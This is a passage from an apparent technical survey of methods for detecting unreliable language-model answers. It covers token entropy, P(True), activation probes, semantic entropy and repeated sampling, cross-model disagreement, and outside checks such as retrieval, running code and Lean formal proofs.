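Entropy uses the whole distribution instead of one token's probability. If the chosen token has a probability of 60% and a single alternative has the other 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If forty alternatives have 1% each, it is 3.1 bits, although the chosen token's probability hasn't changed. Researchers usually either take the highest entropy in the text or average it over all the tokens, which hides a single uncertain token just as perplexity does.

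A score such as perplexity can rank answers by how likely they are to be right without giving the probability that each one is right. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), perplexity had an AUROC of 0.71 but a calibration error of about 0.74. An average token probability of 97% measures how likely the wording was, so it gives no reason to expect 97% of such answers to be right.

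### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) proposed a measurement aimed directly at the answer. The researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probabilities of the two replies:

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p(\text{"true"})}{p(\text{"true"})+p(\text{"false"})}.$$

Steyvers and colleagues used this method for short answers. It requires token probabilities and a second run of the model, which *U-Space* measured at about 0.3 seconds per question on Gemma 4.

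The 2022 results were encouraging, especially for larger models, but P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.531 to 0.624 on the three recent reasoning models in *U-Space*. Part of the decline may be because the second run included the question and the final answer but not the reasoning, so the model had to judge in one step an answer that it had needed a long trace to find.

### Probes

A linear probe looks for signs of error in the activations. Researchers collect answers, grade them, and record the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a weight for each number in the vector so that

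$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

matches the grades as closely as possible. An even simpler version, the mass-mean probe, averages the activations for wrong answers, subtracts the average for right ones, and scores a new answer by how far it lies in that direction.

Probes need access to activations and graded answers, but they take little compute to run once fitted. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that a probe trained on final grades doesn't need the model to generate any further text. It also notes that good overall calibration can hide poor performance on particular kinds of failure, because wrong traces are a minority of the data.

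Detection also depends on which token the probe reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found a strong signal of correctness immediately after the prompt, before the model had written anything. The signal weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact tokens of the answer, and rose again towards the end without regaining that peak. A probe that reads only the last token of a long explanation therefore misses the strongest signal.

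Probes do well on the kind of question they were fitted to and much worse elsewhere. The *U-Space* researchers fitted several kinds on 256 graded answers from one benchmark, used another 256 to choose the settings, and applied the result to three other benchmarks. These are the average AUROCs:

| Model | Linear, same benchmark | Linear, other benchmarks | Mass-mean, same benchmark | Mass-mean, other benchmarks |
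|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4** | 0.810 | 0.649 | 0.773 | 0.731 |
| **Qwen3.5** | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.722 | 0.687 |
| **Magistral 1.1** | 0.754 | 0.616 | 0.700 | 0.686 |

The linear probe comes out ahead on the benchmark it was fitted to but falls behind on others. An activation vector contains thousands of numbers, so a probe fitted to a few hundred examples can easily pick up features of one benchmark that are unrelated to whether an answer is wrong. Averaging is less prone to this. Two more complex probes fitted to Gemma 4's trivia answers scored exactly 0.500 on the other three benchmarks, as they would if they gave every answer the same score.

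*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found a similar result. Probes on activations performed well on familiar data but lost much of their advantage on new tasks, while several simpler features based on probabilities held up better.

### Following uncertainty through a trace

An average also ignores the order of the measurements. Suppose a model's uncertainty is measured at five points in each of two traces, giving 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 bits in the first and 1.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 0.5 bits in the second. Both average 1 bit, but uncertainty falls steadily to zero in the first trace and only fluctuates in the second. Fitting a straight line to each trace captures the difference. The line falls by 0.5 bits per measurement in the first trace and 0.1 in the second, and it explains 100% and 10% of the variation ($r^2$), respectively.

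Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, built their predictions from features like these. At every token they measured three things:

- the entropy of the distribution
- the quantity $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when $p$ is 50%
- how sensitive $p$ is to small changes in the model's parameters, an estimate of how well the training data support that token

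They repeated all three for the final answer, measuring at each point in the trace how uncertain the model was about the answer it would eventually give, which made six series per trace. They summarised each series by its slope, its $r^2$ and its averages over the early, middle and late parts of the trace, giving 30 numbers per trace.

They then trained a simple classifier (a logistic regression) on those numbers, separately for each of five small models and two datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and ProntoQA (small logic puzzles). The table compares the classifier with self-certainty, an existing score that measures how far each next-token distribution is from giving every token the same probability.

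| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1, 8B** | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| **Llama 3.2, 1B** | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| **Qwen2.5, 0.5B** | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B** | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| **Qwen3, 0.6B** | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

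The best result, 0.807, comes from the smallest model on school mathematics. The same model was close to chance on the logic puzzles.

Uncertainty was generally higher in wrong traces and fell less as they went on. (The paper's discussion section reverses the slope comparison, but its results for individual models support this reading.) Uncertainty followed a straight line more closely, giving a higher $r^2$, in correct traces for Llama 3.1 but in wrong traces for the reasoning models.

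In one example, Qwen3 had to calculate how much more likely one outcome of some dice rolls was than another. It correctly calculated probabilities of 50% and 25% but then gave their ratio, 200%, instead of the expected answer, their difference of 25%. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times its surrounding level at the point in the trace where the model chose the ratio. But there were other peaks, including large ones at the start of the trace and at the "Final Answer" heading, so a peak alone doesn't show where a mistake is.

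The AUROC was as high as 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens, so Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a system could abandon bad attempts early. But traces on GSM8K are often short. The smallest model in Ghosal and colleagues' "Wait" experiments averaged 385 tokens on GSM8K, so 300 tokens may be most of a trace.

Slope may also partly measure length. If uncertainty falls by 2 bits over 200 tokens, the slope is −0.01 bits per token, but the same fall over 800 tokens gives a slope of only −0.0025. Comparing slope with trace length, or measuring it against the fraction of the trace completed, would show how much the shape of the uncertainty curve helps to detect unreliable answers beyond what length alone does.

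### How U-Space estimates uncertainty

*U-Space* estimates uncertainty from a model's activations without using graded answers. The researchers start with published lists of words that express doubt or certainty, sorted into four categories (ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty). Each word corresponds to a direction in the model's final layer that raises the word's probability. The researchers estimate how changes at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model affect the final layer, and use this to translate each word's direction back to the earlier layer. For each category, they average the doubt words' directions and subtract the average of the certainty words' directions. They then adjust the four results to be at right angles to one another.

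To score an answer, they take the activation at the marker that ends the reasoning trace and measure how far it points in each of the four directions. They scale these four numbers, $a_1$ to $a_4$, so that their squares add up to 1, and calculate

$$A=\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\ln^2\!\left(1+e^{2a_c}\right)}.$$

If the activation points equally towards doubt in all four categories, each $a_c$ is 0.5 and $A$ is about 2.6. If it points equally towards certainty, each $a_c$ is −0.5 and $A$ is about 0.6. The formula stops certainty in one category from cancelling doubt in another. The final score is $A$ multiplied by the average entropy of the trace.

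When the researchers pushed Qwen3.5's activations along the directions towards ambiguity during its reasoning, the model also began to write less confidently. The score detects more than hedging in the text, because counting the same doubt words in the traces gave AUROCs of only 0.559 to 0.634.

To find out what each signal adds to trace length, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results. Averaged over three models and four benchmarks:

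| Signal | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace length** | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| **Probability of the first token** | 0.533 | 0.525 |
| **P(True)** | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| **Average log-probability** | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| **Average entropy** | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| **U-Space score** | 0.711 | 0.692 |

The first token predicts poorly because it opens the reasoning trace, long before any answer. The U-Space score is highest in both columns and, once the directions are available, adds less than a thousandth of a second per answer. But its lead over counting tokens is small when lengths vary freely, and on Magistral counting tokens was better (0.678 against 0.657). The second column shows that the score contains information that length doesn't, so a natural next test would be whether combining the two gives a better warning.

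### Making a trace longer without adding information

The counting experiment on Gemma 4 lengthens only the count, so it tests how a score changes with trace length alone, which sorting by length can't show. A good measure of uncertainty shouldn't change as the count gets longer.

Adding counting to the trace changed most of the scores. Totals, such as the summed negative log-probability, rose because every number in the count added a little more. Averages moved towards the value for counting, which is very predictable. For example, if a 100-token trace has an average entropy of 0.5 bits, adding 900 tokens that average 0.01 bits lowers the overall average to 0.059 bits, so the model appears less than an eighth as uncertain as before.

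The value of $A$ changed modestly at first and then levelled off, because it comes from a single position, not an average over the trace. The researchers didn't test the full U-Space score this way, but it would presumably fall as well, because it multiplies $A$ by the average entropy, which the count lowers.

Ordinary padding is less predictable than counting, and the experiment covers one model and only easy questions. Still, it shows how long justifications can mislead software as well as people. If an uncertain model pads its text with predictable sentences, averaging token probabilities over that text will make the model look more confident.

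### Signals that change meaning between models

The link between an answer's token probability and its correctness can reverse when a model's reasoning mode is turned on. Althoubi predicted whether answers were right from a weighted sum of six signals, including the log-probability of the answer tokens, the length of the trace and the agreement between repeated answers. In Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, although the model's parameters were the same. A higher probability thus counted against an answer when reasoning was on, probably because the trace had already committed the model to that answer.

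The weights describe what the probability adds once the other five signals are known, not how well it predicts on its own. They are small compared with the weights on agreement (1.943 and 1.018), and Althoubi gives no margins of error. In Qwen3-32B the weight was negative in both modes. But it was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of the four others, so the reversal in the 8B model is probably not a fluke.

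The entropy of the answer tokens was no more consistent. In the larger Olmo 3 model, its AUROC was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME, although both test open-ended mathematics.

Thresholds cause a separate problem. Althoubi fitted the six weights on one family of models and used them on another. The table gives the calibration error on benchmarks that played no part in the fitting:

| Fitted on | Used on Gemma 3 | Used on Olmo 3 | Used on Qwen3 |
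|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3** | 0.148 | 0.343 | 0.142 |
| **Olmo 3** | 0.264 | 0.097 | 0.152 |
| **Qwen3** | 0.189 | 0.097 | 0.099 |

With the weights from Gemma 3, the error on Olmo 3 was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for Olmo 3's own weights. The ranking of answers suffered much less, with an AUROC of 0.837 compared with 0.870. A developer could still use the borrowed score to decide which answers to check first, but a rule such as "withhold anything below 70%" would withhold the wrong number of answers. The weights from Qwen3 worked on Olmo 3 as well as its own did, but a developer can't tell whether borrowed weights work without grading some of the new model's answers.

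Models can differ in how spread out their predictions generally are. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, whose distributions are flatter throughout than those of comparable Qwen3 models, even though its reasoning is more accurate. Suppose a developer accepts traces whose average log-probability is above −0.4. A trace that scores −0.3 would be accepted, but an equally good trace from a model whose log-probabilities are all 0.2 lower would score −0.5 and be rejected.

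The paper's remedy is to standardise the log-probabilities within each trace,

$$z_t=\frac{\ell_t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of a token, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for that trace. Subtracting 0.2 from every $\ell_t$ lowers $\mu$ by 0.2 as well, so $z_t$ stays the same. What remains is the shape of the trace. The cost is that a trace with high uncertainty throughout can look identical to one with low uncertainty throughout, and Grünefeld and colleagues found that the overall level helps to identify wrong answers. Comparing each trace with others from the same model would keep that information, but it requires a sample of the model's traces.

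### Correcting for length

Length distorts many of these scores even in ordinary text. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured this on translation, where output length depends mostly on the original's length and is only weakly related to quality. Scores based on the probability of the whole text still indicated more uncertainty for longer translations, while perplexity and average entropy, which should not penalise long texts, indicated less.

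Their correction fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the number of tokens $n$, and keeps the difference:

$$u_{\text{corrected}}=u-(\alpha n+\beta).$$

Suppose the line is $0.1n+1$. A 50-token translation with a score of 7 is 1 above the predicted 6, and a 200-token translation with a score of 20 is 1 below the predicted 21. The longer translation looks more doubtful on raw scores, but less doubtful than most texts of its length once the scores are corrected. Nobody has to grade the translations to fit the line.

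Removing every trace of length would be a mistake when long answers really are worse. On GSM8K, accuracy fell as the answers got longer. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length, $\delta n+\gamma$, and subtract that too:

$$u_{\text{corrected}}=u-(\alpha n+\beta)-(\delta n+\gamma).$$

If quality falls with length, $\delta$ is negative, so the last term adds uncertainty to longer answers. This version requires some graded answers. The two scores must also be on comparable scales, or one of the lines will outweigh the other.

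The researchers tested the correction by rejecting the most uncertain outputs and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is rejecting at random and 1 is always rejecting the worst. On translation, the correction raised the score for whole-text probability by an average of 0.09 to 0.18, depending on how they measured quality. On GSM8K, it didn't improve the score for whole-text probability but raised the score for perplexity by 0.09. This makes sense because long answers on GSM8K are more often wrong, and whole-text probability already rates long answers as less certain, while perplexity rates them as more certain.

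Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line may be too simple to describe how uncertainty changes with length in reasoning traces. They tested models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on translations, one-sentence summaries and school problems. A trace of 20,000 tokens may pass through several phases, and its uncertainty needn't rise or fall steadily.

### What users of closed models can see

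Like chatbot users, developers who pay for access to a closed model often can't get token probabilities. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could get them with reasoning switched off, but the list came back empty when the developer also required a fixed output format. A user of Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash reports a similar refusal in *Get logprobs at output token level*. These are individual reports about particular models, and companies change such settings often. Activations are harder to get, since reading them generally requires having the model's parameters.

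A developer without access to token probabilities or internal states can ask the model how confident it is, but how well its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on how much it writes first. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 when it answered immediately and 0.80 after 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. More accurate answers can't explain all of this improvement, because on factual questions 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%.

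Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence estimate to report and has to explore possible answers in writing before it can produce one. The probes that found a strong signal straight after the prompt in other models suggest instead that the information may already be in the activations, in a form the model doesn't use when asked for a number. A developer who can't read the activations has to get the information from text, either by letting the model write more or by having it answer several times.

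## Detecting unreliable answers by repeated sampling and outside checks

A developer who can't see token probabilities can still estimate how unsure a model is by asking it the same question several times. The software usually picks tokens with some randomness, so an unsure model tends to give different answers. This test compares only the final answers, so the length and fluency of the explanations don't affect it.

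Suppose the chatbot from the opening example answers the time-zone question ten times. It says Russia five times, France three times and the United States twice, each time with several paragraphs of support. When asked ten times which planet has the shortest day, it says Jupiter every time. The repeated answers show that the model is less sure of Russia than of Jupiter, although a reader who saw only one reply to each question might find Russia better supported.

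In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write 40 reasoning traces per question, then took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. They called this version of repeated sampling "self-consistency". They expected correct lines of reasoning to lead to the same answer and mistakes to lead to many different ones. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, self-consistency raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

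An answer's share of the samples estimates its probability, averaged over all the traces the model might write. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the true probability of "Russia" is 45%, "Russia" will come up three to six times in about 80% of ten-sample tests.

In the example, voting still produces the wrong answer, Russia. The split between the answers is the only warning, so a developer needs to measure the disagreement as well as count the votes.

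### Grouping answers by meaning

Matching answers are easy to count when each is a number or a letter. But "Russia", "It's Russia" and "The Russian Federation has the most" are the same answer in different words, and a program that compares the text would count them as three. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups answers by meaning before counting them. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other, given the question.

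Semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups. If $M$ samples fall into groups of $n_1, n_2, \dots$ answers, the simplest version is

$$SE=-\sum_i \frac{n_i}{M}\ln\frac{n_i}{M}.$$

For the split of 5, 3 and 2, this gives

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 1.03\text{ nats}.$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. Ten answers with ten different meanings give an entropy of 2.30 nats, and ten with the same meaning give 0. A second version of the measure weights the answers by their token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting worked about as well.

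In tests on models from 2023, which answered each question in one sentence, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task. An entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer averaged 0.691, and P(True) averaged 0.698. Semantic entropy can make mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. When a model gave the launch of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put the two in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

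The same idea can check a longer text claim by claim. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims whose answers varied in meaning were more likely to be false. But this check would miss the mistake about Russia if the model consistently gets the facts about Kaliningrad and Kamchatka right, because each of those claims would pass.

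### Errors that repeat

If the chatbot gives the wrong answer "Russia" all ten times, semantic entropy is 0, the same as for Jupiter, so the answer looks certain. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy compares an answer with the model's other possible answers, not with the facts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed the method for errors that change from one attempt to the next, not for misconceptions learned from training data.

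Misconceptions are a hard test for the method. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, semantic entropy scored only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), while probes on the model's activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these cases self-consistent errors. They took each model's most probable answer and drew 15 more at random. If the answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. They then tested how well several methods separated each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

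| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic entropy** | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| **Token probabilities** | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| **P(True)** | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| **Probe fitted on another dataset** | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| **The same, plus a probe on a second model** | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Such an error has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can tie with it but never look more certain. Two of the paper's eight scores for semantic entropy are slightly above 0.5, perhaps because the detector used fresh samples. The drop in the other rows is more informative because those methods don't compare samples. It suggests that an error the model repeats also looks more like a right answer in the model's probabilities and activations.

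Even with this label, the model might sometimes give another answer. If it gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the chance that 15 samples all agree is $0.95^{15}$, or 46%. Tan and colleagues also sampled with less randomness than Farquhar and colleagues did, which makes agreement more likely.

Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. This matters for a detector's overall score. If a share $s$ of a model's errors is self-consistent, the figures above imply an AUROC of roughly

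$$0.46s+0.88(1-s).$$

The figure is 0.84 when a tenth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 when half are. A larger model can therefore make fewer mistakes while semantic entropy becomes worse at finding them.

### How reasoning concentrates wrong answers

Reasoning may add to the problem. Althoubi, whose study ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the collision index is

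$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose five wrong answers consist of three 12s and two 15s. Then

$$C=\frac{3\times2+2\times1}{5\times4}=0.4,$$

so two wrong answers picked at random have a 40% chance of matching. The index is 1 if all five are the same and 0 if all are different.

Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
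|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH-500** | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| **AIME** | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| **AMC** | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| **GPQA-Diamond** | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| **MMLU-Pro** | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Multiple-choice figures are higher partly because there are fewer wrong answers to choose from. Even so, two random wrong guesses on MMLU-Pro, which has nine wrong options per question, would match only 11% of the time.

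A model makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so its average then comes from fewer and probably harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that all nine go in the same direction. All nine also come from just two models in one family.

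Forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point seems to make its answers more varied, as happened in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment. Reasoning of ordinary length may lead a model to settle on one answer, right or wrong, and repeated prompts to reconsider may then lead it to other answers.

### Agreement as a warning and as a vote

Despite these repeated errors, agreement was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's study. The entropy of a model's eight answers had an average AUROC of 0.828 to 0.879, depending on the model. Adding five other signals, including trace length and token probabilities, gave no average improvement on benchmarks not used to fit the combination.

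The averages combine formats with very different results. Agreement scores ranged from 0.918 to 0.956 for the Qwen3 models on MATH-500. They ranged from 0.605 to 0.800 for the eight models on GPQA-Diamond, where answers can easily agree by chance because there are only four options.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is probably right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the most common answer was wrong. The full model agreed with itself more than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini did, but it wasn't more accurate. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but a smaller test that kept both constant found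 the same pattern. Part of the agreement came from the position of the options, so shuffling them between attempts would make agreement a stricter test.

The accuracy of voting depends on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model gives the right option on 40% of attempts. If the other 60% are split evenly between three wrong options, a vote over 64 attempts picks the right one about 95% of the time. If all 60% go to the same wrong option, the vote picks that wrong option about 95% of the time.

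Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that voting often hurts on hard questions. With 64 attempts at each GPQA-Diamond question, voting was less likely than a single attempt to give the right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a minority of questions. Both are small models without reasoning training, and they got most of these questions wrong even before voting.

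For the reasoning models in Althoubi's study, voting did less harm than the collision index suggests. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models got fewer than half of their attempts right on an average of 13.6% of problems per benchmark, compared with 36.9% with reasoning off. Reasoning made the wrong answers more alike, but it also reduced the number of problems on which a wrong answer could win the vote.

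Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to attempts that look more reliable, using eight models and five benchmarks (280 combinations). None significantly beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five did, fewer than the 14 expected by chance alone at the usual significance threshold.

In the 1.5% of cases where weighting changed the outcome, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the other 43.7%, weighting gained about 0.2 percentage points overall, too little to matter much even if the gain is real. In the 2022 experiments, weighting PaLM's answers by average token probability gave 74.1% accuracy on GSM8K, against 74.4% for a plain vote.

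Token probabilities can also help compare questions, but not choose between attempts at the same one. Bahuguna measured the gap in log-probability between the option Qwen2.5-7B chose and the runner-up. Over the whole benchmark, large gaps were 5.9 percentage points more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Between right and wrong answers to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. Agreement is therefore more useful for deciding which questions need checking than for finding their right answers.

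Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models averaged 6,324 tokens per attempt, so eight attempts at one question use about 50,000.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not repeat the first one's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer and fitted a probe to that model's activations. Combining this probe with one fitted to the first model gave the improvement in the last row of their table.

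Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that when one model's samples all agreed, other models disagreed with it more if the answer was wrong. Their method needs only the models' text. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation, in which a second model processes the answer once and the developer measures how low a probability it assigns to the answer's tokens.

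A second model can show only whether two models agree, and they may share a mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a share

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

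If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to 8.8%.

In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families helped little. With one kind of probe, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

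Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But this test misses the error when two models both accept only the false claim, because their answers are consistent.

Using more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, so this problem may grow as models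 improve.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction. But this affects people too, so it doesn't explain why the models' errors were so much more alike.

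The 87% and Tan and colleagues' 9.6% measure different things. The 87% covers only models that had already got a question wrong and had a few wrong options to choose from. The 9.6% also includes questions the second model got right, and it requires that model to repeat the same mistake in every sample of its own wording. A second model can therefore catch many of the first one's repeated errors and still tend to make the same mistake when it gets one wrong.

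The second model should also answer the question before it sees the first one's explanation, since plausible reasoning can mislead an automatic checker as well as a person.

### Checking sources and running code

Retrieved documents can provide evidence from outside a language model's memory. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a chosen collection of documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, which bases its answer on them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends this method for medicine because it reduces unsupported claims, shows where each claim comes from, and makes it easier for the system to decline to answer when the documents contain no evidence.

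A reader can then check whether a source supports a claim. The source may still be wrong or out of date, and a correct source may not support the conclusion. An encyclopedia entry on Russia would confirm the eleven time zones and the distance from Kaliningrad to Kamchatka, so all four paragraphs could carry accurate citations, but none would show that Russia has more time zones than any other country. The reader needs a source that compares countries and includes their overseas territories to check that claim.

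Code allows such a comparison. If a model writes a program instead of an argument, running it shows whether the calculation gives the stated result. The output depends on the instructions and the data, not on how persuasive the model's text is. Tests can also show that the program behaves correctly on particular inputs.

But a program can run perfectly and answer the wrong question. Suppose the chatbot writes one that counts the time zones listed under each country's international two-letter code. French Polynesia, Réunion and most other inhabited French overseas territories have their own codes, so the program would count only one time zone for France and print "Russia". A reader can find the mistake only by examining the chatbot's decision about what counts as part of a country.

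### Formal proof

Mathematics allows a stricter check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its checking program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

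On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. This didn't require anyone to read all 17 million lines, which would have been impossible in a day.

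The communities checked four things:

- The Lean statement of the hypothesis was correct. It already existed in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that the code proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

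Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check covered all 175,187 files. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the main theorems depend.

The proof's length was therefore no reason to believe it. The checkers would have rejected it if any step in its 17 million lines had been unsupported, whereas a chatbot can add a paragraph about Siberia without any check that it supports the conclusion. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proved the same theorems and passed the same kinds of checks, so readers had just as much reason to believe it.

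Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. The Lean version allows zero, so $a=b=c=0$ is a solution and the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

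A mismatch can also occur when the proof is valid. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Checking what the code states can be a large job, because some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

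A formal proof also doesn't have to be understandable. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof runs to 265 pages, and its 22 November version still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians could be sure the theorem was true before they had a complete explanation that a person could follow.

Few questions people ask chatbots have answers that follow from axioms. If a chatbot says that France has more time zones than Russia, Lean can confirm that twelve is more than eleven, but someone still has to look up how many time zones each country has.

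## Changing what the system shows and when it stops

After a warning flags an answer, a developer can have a stronger model answer instead, change what the user sees, or ask a person to check the answer. A developer can also act earlier by limiting how much the model writes.

### Caps, instructions and penalties

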